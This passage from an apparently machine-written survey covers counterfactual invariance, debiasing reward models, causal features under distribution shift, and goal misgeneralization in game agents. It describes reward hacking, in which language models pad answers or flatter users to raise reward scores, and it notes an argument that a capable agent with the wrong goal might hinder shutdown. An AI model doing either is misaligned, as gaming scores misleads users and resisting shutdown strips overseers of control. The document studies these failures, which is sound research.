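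## Product reviews and reward models: declaring that a feature must not matter

Hospital records and rental logs have a column for each variable, so developers can drop a column or limit its weight. A product review has no such columns, and whether the reviewer liked the product affects many words, so a model can pick it up from any of them. Developers may still want to declare that the reviewer's opinion must not matter for a certain prediction. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives such declarations a precise meaning and shows that the right way to train a model to satisfy one depends on whether the text caused the label or the label caused the text.

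### A prediction that would have been the same

Suppose an online shop wants to predict whether readers will vote a review helpful, and wants to judge favourable and unfavourable reviews alike. Call the text $X$ and the vote $Y$, and let $Z$ be the attribute that must not matter, here whether the review is favourable. $X(z)$ is the text the reviewer would have written if the attribute had been $z$ and everything that depends on it had changed accordingly. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

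$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

So the developers name a feature of the input, whereas an invariance specification lists mechanisms that may change.

A common check is to replace "great" with "awful" and see whether the prediction changes. This only approximates the definition, because a reviewer who disliked a pair of shoes might also have mentioned a split seam. Nobody sees both versions of a review, so a team can't train on the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead work out which properties an invariant predictor must have in ordinary data.

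### The same wish, different conditions

An invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that the attribute doesn't influence. How that part relates to the attribute in the data depends on where the data came from.

Readers vote on a review after reading it, so here the text causes the label. Favourable reviews may still get more votes because of confounding, where a common cause such as the type of product affects both. Perhaps people who buy novels write kinder reviews and vote more generously than people who buy printers. Alternatively, the association may come from selection, for example if the shop kept unpopular reviews only when they were favourable.

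With star ratings, by contrast, the label causes the text, because a film reviewer's opinion shapes what they write. The attribute to ignore might be the film's genre. The central theorem gives a condition for each case. In these conditions, $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of" and $\mid Y$ means "among examples with the same label".

| Causal direction | Source of the link between attribute and label | Condition on an invariant predictor |
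|---|---|---|
| Text causes label | Confounding, without selection | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Text causes label | Selection, without confounding | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Label causes text | Either | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

The second row also requires the assumption that once we know the attribute and the part of the text it doesn't affect, the rest of the text gives no more information about the label.

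A made-up example shows why the conditions differ. Suppose 80% of comedy reviews and 40% of horror reviews are favourable. A model that ignores genre recognises praise 90% of the time and mistakes criticism for praise 10% of the time. It therefore labels 74% of comedy reviews favourable (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 42% of horror reviews. Its predictions depend on genre overall, but not among reviews with the same true rating. If the developers required equal overall rates, the model would have to become less accurate or judge comedy reviews more strictly, which would require detecting the genre.

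With helpfulness votes, the opposite mistake is possible. Let half of all reviews be detailed, whether or not they are favourable, and suppose readers vote as follows because of the confounding by product type:

| Share voted helpful | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 90% | 50% |
| Brief | 50% | 10% |

A model that scores only the amount of detail is invariant, and its scores have the same distribution for favourable and unfavourable reviews. But among the reviews that readers voted helpful, 64% of the favourable ones are detailed, compared with 83% of the unfavourable ones, because an unfavourable review needed more detail to win votes. A team that required favourable and unfavourable reviews with the same label to have the same distribution of scores would therefore penalise a model that already does what the team wants.

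### Turning the condition into a penalty

To enforce a condition, Veitch and colleagues add a term to the training objective that measures how far the predictions violate it. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which looks for the largest difference between two groups' averages over a chosen family of functions. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For an attribute with two values, the unconditional penalty is

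$$\lambda\;\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z=0),\; P(f(X)\mid Z=1)\big)$$

and the conditional penalty adds up the same comparison within each label:

$$\lambda \sum_y \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z=0, Y=y),\; P(f(X)\mid Z=1, Y=y)\big)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily a violation counts against accuracy.

The team tested both penalties on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, using BERT, a small language model by current standards. In one task the model predicted helpfulness votes, and in the other it predicted whether the shop had tagged the product as clothing, a case where the label causes the text. The attribute was again whether the review was favourable, and the team made it correlate with the label in the training data. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews and measured how much the predictions changed.

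The penalty that matched the causal direction made the predictions more stable and gave the best accuracy when the association changed. In the tagging task, a model trained with the unconditional penalty was more sensitive to the swapped adjectives than one trained with no penalty. So a team with the right goal could make the problem worse by assuming the wrong causal structure, as the comedy example suggests.

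### What the penalty leaves open

The conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. For example, a model could predict "helpful" for favourable reviews written in the morning and unfavourable ones written in the evening, and "unhelpful" for all others. If half the favourable reviews and half the unfavourable ones are written in the morning, the model predicts "helpful" for half of each group, so the unconditional penalty is zero. But the prediction would flip if any reviewer had held the opposite opinion and written at the same time of day.

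*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) uses an abstract version of this example and proves that no set of independence conditions limits how often a prediction would change if the attribute changed. A low penalty is therefore a reason to run stress tests, but it can't replace them. The paper also shows that when all variables are discrete, an invariant predictor is almost always limited to variables that the attribute doesn't affect. If the attribute affects every variable, the only invariant predictor gives everyone the same answer. This is a problem for text, where an opinion can affect nearly every sentence.

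Invariance can also be the wrong goal. Veitch and colleagues show that it can discard information that would be useful in every environment. For example, "terrifying" is praise in a review of a horror film. Genre affects whether the word appears, so a predictor that must be invariant to genre can't use it, even if horror fans in every environment mean it as praise.

### Scores that train language models

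Many developers now face the same problem with reward models. To train a chatbot, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to give any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, usually by assuming that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

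If people tended to prefer longer answers in the comparisons, perhaps because those answers contained more information, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. The language model can then raise its score by padding its answers. Headings, bullet points and compliments to the user can raise the score in the same way. Researchers call this reward hacking. As in the pneumonia case, using the predictor creates the new environment. The language model produces padded answers that were rare in the comparisons, and the score no longer tracks what people wanted.

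In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the penalties of Veitch and colleagues to reward models. To test for flattery, they used questions in which the user suggests an answer but sounds unsure. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response 80% of the time and to the rejected response 20% of the time. They then trained a language model with each version of the reward model and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, for 93% of the prompts, all 50 responses contained the phrase. The unconditional penalty reduced this share to 63%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 20%.

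The theorem may explain why the conditional penalty did better. People normally read an answer before judging it, but here the researchers added the phrase according to the label. Even a perfect reward model would therefore score answers with the phrase higher on average, and the unconditional penalty would punish the model for that.

The ranking didn't hold everywhere. On film reviews in which every positive example mentioned a concept such as music or acting, the conditional penalty reduced reliance on that concept most. But average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept fell to 58%, compared with 74% for the ordinary reward model and 88% with the unconditional penalty. On restaurant reviews, both penalties raised accuracy to well over 90%. Wang and colleagues leave the reasons for these differences to future work, so a developer would have to try both penalties on each new dataset.

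### Naming what should matter instead

These penalties work only on features that somebody has named. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has the same limit, since it trains preference models on examples altered to target specific biases. So does *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which deals with five features of style, including length and the number of paragraphs. A language model optimized to score well may exploit a feature other than those five.

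*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) therefore specifies what *should* affect the score. Its method, Crome, uses a separate language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. That model then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. To discourage reliance on everything else, Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. For example, if the question is about baking bread, a long, polished answer about tax law ties with a short one.

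On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer, Crome scored 87.8%, against 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier method that also adds artificial examples. All three used the same 9-billion-parameter base model. The gain over the earlier method was largest on safety questions, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 87.1%. But Crome still lost about 20% of its accuracy when the test items were reworded without changing their meaning, compared with 22% for the earlier method.

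In Crome, another model chooses what matters instead of the developers. The main experiments used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for this, and a weaker model still gave an improvement, to 85.2%. We can't tell from either result whether users would agree with the list of qualities.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming the features that must not matter. Their reward model, CausalRM, splits its internal representation of an answer into a causal part, which determines the score, and a non-causal part. An extra component predicts people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. A penalty also limits how much information the causal part can hold.

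In one test, 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data were given the opening "Sure, here is the response:". The test answers got the opening at random. Compared with training on clean data, average accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same source fell by 11.4 percentage points for an ordinary reward model and by 1.7 for CausalRM.

This is a good result, but it is hard to explain from the method's description. An opening that appears mostly in preferred answers does help to predict preferences, so the training objective pushes it out of the non-causal part, and the obvious place left for it is the causal part. Perhaps the limit on information removes it from there too. But nothing in the data shows that the opening is irrelevant, so a developer couldn't rely on the method to discard the next such feature while keeping one that matters.

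### When length or agreement is part of the quality

A request for a proof usually needs a longer answer than a request for a date. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) accepts that some of the correlation between length and reward reflects real information and shouldn't be removed. It also cites evidence that length and flattery are linked. A language model trained to exploit one also became worse on the other.

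Removing the preference for length can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to almost three times the length. A model that scored only correctness would rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not it was padded. The oldest model favoured the padded version. Several newer ones, whose makers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, ranked the incorrect answer above the correct one more often when the correct answer was padded.

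Fein and colleagues narrowed these gaps by finding and removing the direction in a model's internal representation that separates padded answers from concise ones. Average accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The same approach failed for agreement with the user. The reward models preferred a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer. The researchers found no linear correction that reduced this without reducing agreement with users who were right or doing some other damage. The flattery test by Wang and colleagues has a related problem. Its users always suggested the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right." was always true, and the penalty taught the model to avoid a true statement.

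Even measuring the effect of length is difficult, because rewriting an answer to make it longer changes other things too. *RATE* (2024) has a language model rewrite each answer and then rewrite the result back, and compares the two rewrites, so that both contain the changes that rewriting introduces. The estimated effects differ substantially from those based on a single rewrite. In simple stress tests, an apparent effect of length may therefore come from something else the rewriter added.

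*CoLD* (2025) describes an earlier method that separates a score for length from a score for quality and recombines them according to the query. A developer who uses it declares that length should matter to different degrees for different requests, rather than that it must not matter at all.

### Deciding prompt by prompt

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) declare separately for each prompt whether demographic information should matter. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a man or a woman, or a black or a white person. Following a policy developed with domain experts, they labelled a pair "invariant" if both prompts should get the same answer, "dependent" if a correct answer needs the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either would be acceptable. A request for help with a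 cover letter would presumably be invariant, while a question about cancer screening may depend on the patient's sex.

They started with a small language model that they had fine-tuned only on conversations that mention no people. It treated the groups alike but wasn't very helpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the invariant pairs made it more helpful but also made its answers differ more between groups. Part of the reason was the reward model, which gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. The training method compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so it could not detect a difference between the two prompts in a pair.

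The most direct remedy was to push the model towards the same next-word probabilities under both prompts. This worked well on tests with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. But in open-ended answers, which those tests don't cover, the model inserted short remarks about the person's race or gender, and the answers to the two prompts diverged as they went on.

A better method took the answers to one prompt, changed the words for race or gender to match the other prompt, and scored them under that other prompt alongside its own answers. Because the prompt was the same, any difference in average score came from the answers, and training penalised that difference. Three language models acting as judges rated this method highest for consistency in open-ended answers, and all the methods ended with similar helpfulness scores on prompts that mention no one. But every remedy only slowed the growth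 of the differences, and none restored the starting model's even treatment of groups.

Demir and colleagues call their labels contestable claims about when a person's background should change an answer. They label positively framed requests as invariant by default, and label a pair as dependent only if the labeller can cite the specific content that should differ. When they trained on both kinds of pair but applied the penalty only to the invariant ones, the answers to dependent prompts did not get worse.

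## Sixteen prediction tasks: whether causal features carry over to new populations

Labelling prompts pair by pair and listing the mechanisms that might change in a hospital both take a lot of work. Many researchers have hoped to avoid this work by training a model only on features that cause the outcome. If the mechanism that produces the outcome is the same everywhere, such a model might carry over to new hospitals, states or years without anyone listing in advance what will differ there.

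In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (NeurIPS 2024), Nastl and Hardt tested this shortcut on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has training environments and at least one new environment for testing. For example, models that predict income are tested on New England after training on other parts of the United States, and models that predict unemployment are tested on people without a high school diploma.

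### Sorting the features

Nobody knows the true causal graph for data like these, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and a doctor's advice. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The wider group of "arguably causal" features also includes those that may be both causes and effects, and those that plausibly but not certainly affect the outcome. Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

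In the diabetes task, the models predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the environments are racial groups. Only four of the 25 features count as causal: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. The arguably causal group has 17 features, including those four. It also includes obesity, diet and exercise, which affect the risk of diabetes but can also be affected by it, since people change their habits after a diagnosis and insulin can make them gain weight. The six anti-causal features include high blood pressure, strokes and health insurance. Health insurance is in this group because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get it.

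A strictly causal model of diabetes therefore ignores body weight. For predicting deaths in intensive care, the strict group has five of the 7,491 features: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. None of them records how ill the patient is. The theory requires all the direct causes. Nastl and Hardt hoped the arguably causal group would cover every cause in the data, so that group is the fairer test of the theory.

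### More features, better predictions

For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, including ensembles of decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shifts. They tried 50 settings for each kind and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new one, within the margin of error, and the models that used the arguably causal features did at least as well as those that used the strictly causal ones.

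Models with all the features were also more stable in seven tasks, meaning that their accuracy dropped significantly less in the new environment than that of models with only causal features. The causal model had the smaller drop only in the task on hospital deaths, where it predicted the more common outcome for everyone. The accuracy of such a model changes only when the share of patients with that outcome changes. Models with only causal features did essentially this in seven of the 16 tasks, so part of the comparison is between a useful model and one that had learned almost nothing. Models with the arguably causal features mostly avoid this problem, and in 15 tasks their drop was indistinguishable from that of models with all the features.

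Accuracy is a crude measure for rare outcomes, because a model can score well by never predicting them. Nastl and Hardt repeated the analysis with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the group with the outcome and the group without it, and reached the same conclusions.

Anti-causal features are symptoms or other consequences of the outcome, and their link to it can easily differ in a new environment. Used alone, they did no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two of five tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. Surprisingly, adding them to the causal features still improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

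Nastl and Hardt probably misclassified some features, so they also removed or added one feature at a time and tested hundreds of random subsets. They found one exception, the task of predicting whether students at other schools will answer a question correctly in an online tutoring program. Leaving out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, improved the predictions. But the skill clearly affects whether a student gets the answer right, so this exception doesn't support using causal features either.

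### Invariant risk minimization and how it fails

Some methods try to learn stable relationships from the data, without anyone sorting the features. The best known is invariant risk minimization (IRM), which the 2019 paper of that name introduced. It learns a representation $\Phi$ of the features and a predictor $w$ that uses it, and requires the same $w$ to be the best one in every training environment:

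$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

In the earlier test-ordering example, $X$ is a known cause, the illness is $Y = X + U$, and test orders are $Z = kY + V$. Suppose $k$ is 1 in one training hospital and 2 in another. The best predictor is $0.5X + 0.5Z$ in the first and $0.2X + 0.4Z$ in the second, so a representation that keeps both variables breaks the rule. A representation that keeps only $X$ satisfies it, because the best prediction from $X$ is $X$ itself in both hospitals.

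But with only two hospitals, the rule also allows a bad solution. Let the representation be the single number $(Z - X)/2$, so that $w$ is just a multiplier. The best multiplier is 1 in both hospitals. The mean squared errors are 1.5 and 0.5, which average 1, the same as for $X$ alone, so the training objective does not favour the causal predictor. In a new hospital with $k = -1$, this solution's error is 6.5, compared with 1 for $X$ alone. A third training hospital with a different $k$ would rule it out.

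Training on data from more hospitals doesn't help if the hospitals differ in the wrong respect. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two causes of skin cancer and two symptoms. If the training populations differ only in the average level of one cause, the ordinary model with all four features is the best one in each population, so IRM returns that model. In a new population where both causes and one symptom shift by an amount $t$, the model's mean squared error is $1/3 + t^2/9$, which grows without limit as $t$ increases.

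Hidden common causes make IRM fail in another way. In a simulation in *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025), the outcome rises with a feature within each environment, but a hidden variable shifts between environments and makes the overall trend downward. IRM and two other methods designed for new environments learned the downward trend.

IRM did not help with the real data either. Eight of the 16 tasks had enough training environments for it, and neither IRM nor four related methods improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of them. Nastl and Hardt chose the strength of IRM's penalty by accuracy in the training environments, which does not measure stability elsewhere. That may have made IRM perform worse, but a developer with no data from the new environment would have the same difficulty.

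Algorithms that search for causes automatically did worse than experts. One of them, the PC algorithm, returned any causes in only 4 of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it returned the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause, but this is plainly a result of being unemployed.

### Who has to prove what

Nastl and Hardt conclude that, for data like these, people might as well train the best possible model on all available features. They put the burden of proof on proponents of causal methods, asking them to produce real benchmark datasets where these methods succeed. This is a reasonable demand after 16 tasks without a success, especially since the tests included the proponents' own methods.

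They don't claim to have refuted the theory that favours causal predictors in the worst case, but they argue that tabular datasets like theirs are unlikely to meet its conditions. They also point out that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee, but much less in California.

They suggest one possible explanation for why predictors using all the features did best. Suppose a new environment contains the same kinds of people as the old ones, only in different proportions. If people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome everywhere, the best predictor in one environment is the best in all, and leaving out features cannot improve it.

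### Were the causal features stable?

In their reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) question whether the features labelled causal had the property that matters, a stable relationship with the outcome across environments. They used plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show how much each feature's relationship with the outcome changed between environments, and looked at three tasks where using all the features had the largest advantage. Many of the largest changes were in features labelled causal or arguably causal, such as birthplace and race in the income task, and age and some disabilities in the public health insurance task. For many non-causal features, the relationship barely changed.

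Birthplace is an example of how this can happen. Someone born in Boston who lives in Texas has moved across the country, often for work, while one who lives in New England may never have left. The link between birthplace and income therefore depends on who moves, which the data may not fully record. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that hidden variables confounded the relationships. They say that in either case the study shows that the assumptions behind causal generalisation did not hold, and doesn't test what happens when they do.

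Machlanski and colleagues object that Nastl and Hardt didn't check features for stability before including them, but a developer would struggle to do this for a new environment because the check requires outcomes from that environment, which developers usually don't have. A change in the link between a single feature and the outcome can also mislead. For example, the link between age and insurance can change because some other cause of insurance has become more common among older people, even if the full mechanism that determines insurance is the same.

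Machlanski and colleagues also ran a small simulation to show when causal features win. The outcome is

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top \mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ is a list of features they call non-causal, and the noise has variance 1. In training, $s$ is 1. When $s$ stayed at 1 in the test data, the model with all the features did better. When they changed it to −1, which reverses the relationship between $\mathbf{r}$ and the outcome, the model with only $x$ did better.

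If $\mathbf{r}$ is unrelated to $x$ and $B$ is the variance of $\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}$, the errors are easy to work out:

| $s$ in the test data | All features | Only $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1$ | $1 + B$ |
| 0.5 | $1 + 0.25B$ | $1 + 0.25B$ |
| 0 | $1 + B$ | $1$ |
| −1 | $1 + 4B$ | $1 + B$ |

So the unstable features are worth using until their relationship with the outcome has lost half its strength. But the simulation doesn't really show that causes are better than other features. In a causal model, an equation that produces $y$ from $\mathbf{r}$ makes $\mathbf{r}$ a cause of $y$, and a change in $s$ changes the mechanism that produces $y$. When the model with only $x$ predicts better, it does so because the coefficient of $x$ stays the same, regardless of which features are called causes.

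### Hidden causes and newer models

Reddy and colleagues (ICLR 2026) attribute the results to hidden common causes. In the food stamps task, a state's economic policies, which the data don't record, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. A feature that doesn't cause the outcome can still help predict it if the feature carries information about such a hidden variable. In simulations with a known hidden cause, adding such features reduced the error.

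They also tested several methods on eight of the real datasets. The average accuracies in the new environments were:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Most of the improvement for XGBoost comes from adding probable causes to the strictly causal features. Adding the remaining features gains only 0.3 points, and the neural network did slightly better without them. These averages come from randomly chosen settings, so such small differences may not mean much, but the averages suggest that the main mistake is leaving out probable causes.

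Reddy and colleagues connect the results to their theory with a measure called sign consistency. They move from a smaller group of features to a larger one and count how often a quantity changes in the direction the theory favours when accuracy improves. For XGBoost, the score was 0.89 for the information that the features give about the outcome within an environment. This is weak evidence for hidden causes, because extra features tend to add information with or without them. The score was also 0.89 for a reduction in concept shift, which they define as the information that the environment gives about the outcome once the features are known. That score is hard to trust, because this quantity can't exceed one bit for a yes-or-no outcome, and their estimates are around two for seven of the eight datasets.

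Other work is mostly consistent with the original finding. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) presents a method that uses only direct causes and proves that this restriction is optimal in the worst case, but the method performed better when given all the variables. Reddy, Verma and colleagues, in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, credit part of the success of ensembles like XGBoost to their ability to infer stable environments from the data.

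Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative. Developers train them in advance on a huge number of tables so that they can make predictions for a new table without further training. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of them on up to three datasets. AUROC generally fell in the new environment, by 0.003 to 0.060, even though several of the models had been trained on artificial tables generated by causal models. Models that did better in the training environment also tended to do better in the new one. Loza and colleagues didn't compare groups of features, but their results support the advice to start with the most accurate model available.

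Causal features have a clearer advantage when people change their own features to get a favourable decision. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) use the example of a bank that predicts who will repay a loan. If higher income makes people more able to repay, applicants who raise their income to qualify also become safer borrowers. If the bank rewards a feature that is only correlated with repayment, applicants can change it without becoming safer. Góis and colleagues prove that a causal classifier can reach zero error after applicants adapt, provided that applicants can change their causal features enough to outweigh any hidden disadvantage. They tested this only on synthetic data, but here the theory covers a specific change with a known cause.

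### A recipe and a declared invariance

The 16 tasks are strong evidence against using causal features as a general recipe for robustness. They provide much less evidence about whether developers can make a model robust to one change they name in advance. A move to another region or racial group changes many mechanisms at once, perhaps including the one that produces the outcome, and nobody specified which of these changes the models should be robust to.

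The two ideas also lead to different models. An invariance specification removes only the influence of the listed mechanisms, so it can keep a symptom whose link to the disease is stable. In the skin cancer example of Kostin and colleagues, using only the two causes gives an error of 1 in every population, and adding the stable symptom reduces it to 0.5 in each. A study that compares only models using the causes with models using all the features doesn't test a model that uses the causes and the stable symptom.

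Nastl and Hardt themselves suggest two tasks where causal methods might help. One is the pneumonia case, and the other involves a documented change in a hospital's records. They cite work by Nestor and co-authors in which models trained on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the hospital changed its information system in 2008. The models largely kept their accuracy when experts had first grouped the raw entries into clinical concepts, so that different entries for the same measurement counted as one. The declared invariance here is that how the software stores a measurement must not affect the prediction. It worked on real data, and it required medical knowledge but no causal graph.

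A proper benchmark would include many changes of this kind. Before seeing any test data, each team would submit its causal graph, its list of mechanisms and the largest change in error it would accept. The organisers would then alter one listed mechanism in steps, such as by moving more blood tests from morning to evening, while keeping everything else the same. If a team's specification is right, its model's error should stay flat while the error of a model with all the features eventually rises. The point where the two errors cross would show how large the change must be before the team's model has the lower error. In other rounds, the organisers should alter something that isn't on the list. In some, they should not tell teams which mechanism will change, to test whether teams can name the right ones.

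Physical devices already make part of this possible. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled laboratories in which researchers can set some variables, measure others and compare the results with a causal model that the team has checked by experiment. Kostin and colleagues trained models on data from three environments in one of these laboratories, a light tunnel, and tested them on an intervention absent from training. Their method also uses a few labelled examples from the new environment to choose between candidate models. They prove that the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the difference in error between the candidates, so a small sample is enough when one model is much worse.

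They also tried gene data with many unrecorded influences, where the standard invariance test accepted no set of features. A benchmark should therefore let a team answer that no stable predictor exists, and give credit when that answer is correct.

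## Game-playing agents: skills that carry over when the goal does not

The models in the last few sections mostly make predictions, which a new environment can only make more or less accurate. An agent chooses actions, and it can fail in a new environment in two ways. It can lose its skills, or keep them and use them to pursue something its developers didn't want. Researchers have mostly studied the second failure in simple video games, where they can move one object and see what the agent does.

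### A coin at the end of every level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past pits and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent received a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which ended the level, and no reward for anything else. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all of which had the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

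The team then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was specified correctly, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But in every training level, "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the reward could not distinguish them, just as the photographs could not distinguish the face generator's alternative pairs of stages.

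The success rate alone could have hidden this, because a character that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent kept moving to the right, past the coin, so the replication suggests that its small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava better.

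"Go right" is also a guess at what the agent learned, since it might have learned to go to the end wall instead. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the agent also has a component that estimates future reward, and its estimates were highest just before the wall and about the same whether or not a coin was visible. So the part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

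In another of the team's games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. When the team tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

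A third case is harder to call a mistake. The team trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nobody had specified whether colour or shape mattered, so training determined by default which one the agent followed.

### Robust skills and robust goals

Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019) proposes treating robustness as having two dimensions, one for capabilities and one for whether the system still pursues the intended objective. It argues that robust capabilities are good only to the extent that the objective is robust too. We might prefer some systems to be totally confused in a new situation rather than competent at pursuing the wrong objective.

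For example, a CoinRun agent that forgot how to jump would fall into the first pit, while one that keeps its skills can get all the way to the wrong place. This hardly matters in a game, but a capable agent with the wrong objective can bring about states that one without those skills would never reach. Mikulik adds that such an agent might hinder people's attempts to shut it down.

The argument assumes that failing outright does little damage. That is often true when a person can take over, but a ventilator that stops can kill the patient. Where the assumption holds, developers have a reason not to make a system's skills robust to unfamiliar conditions until they have evidence that its goal is robust to them too.

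An objection is that we can describe any behaviour as success at some goal. A character that gets stuck behind a crate is perfectly good at standing behind crates. Mikulik concedes that there is no obvious way to measure the two dimensions separately. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ that the agent took:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

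The first number is the probability that an agent pursuing a goal $R$ would take this path, averaged over possible goals. The second is the probability that a mechanical rule $d$, which just reacts to the surroundings, would produce the same path, averaged over such rules. The weights $\eta$ in both averages are how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. If the agent earns little reward in the new environment and the first number is larger, Langosco and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralization.

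On a 20-by-20 grid, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path that mostly wandered at random. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. For CoinRun, the evidence is still the agent's observed behavior and tests like the passable wall.

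### Moving the coin during training

Varying the coin's position during training is the obvious remedy, and it worked surprisingly well in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed the coin somewhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent then found coins anywhere.

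Correcting the agent was harder in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner, then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though by then the cheese was often not in the corner.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few varied levels may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average score, it may have produced this mouse. They prove that, in general, if the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the training's margin of error,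 some policy (a rule for choosing actions) within that margin pursues the wrong goal in every level. Whether training finds such a policy depends on which goal is easier to learn.

Their remedy uses regret, which is how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible score $V$ in a level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

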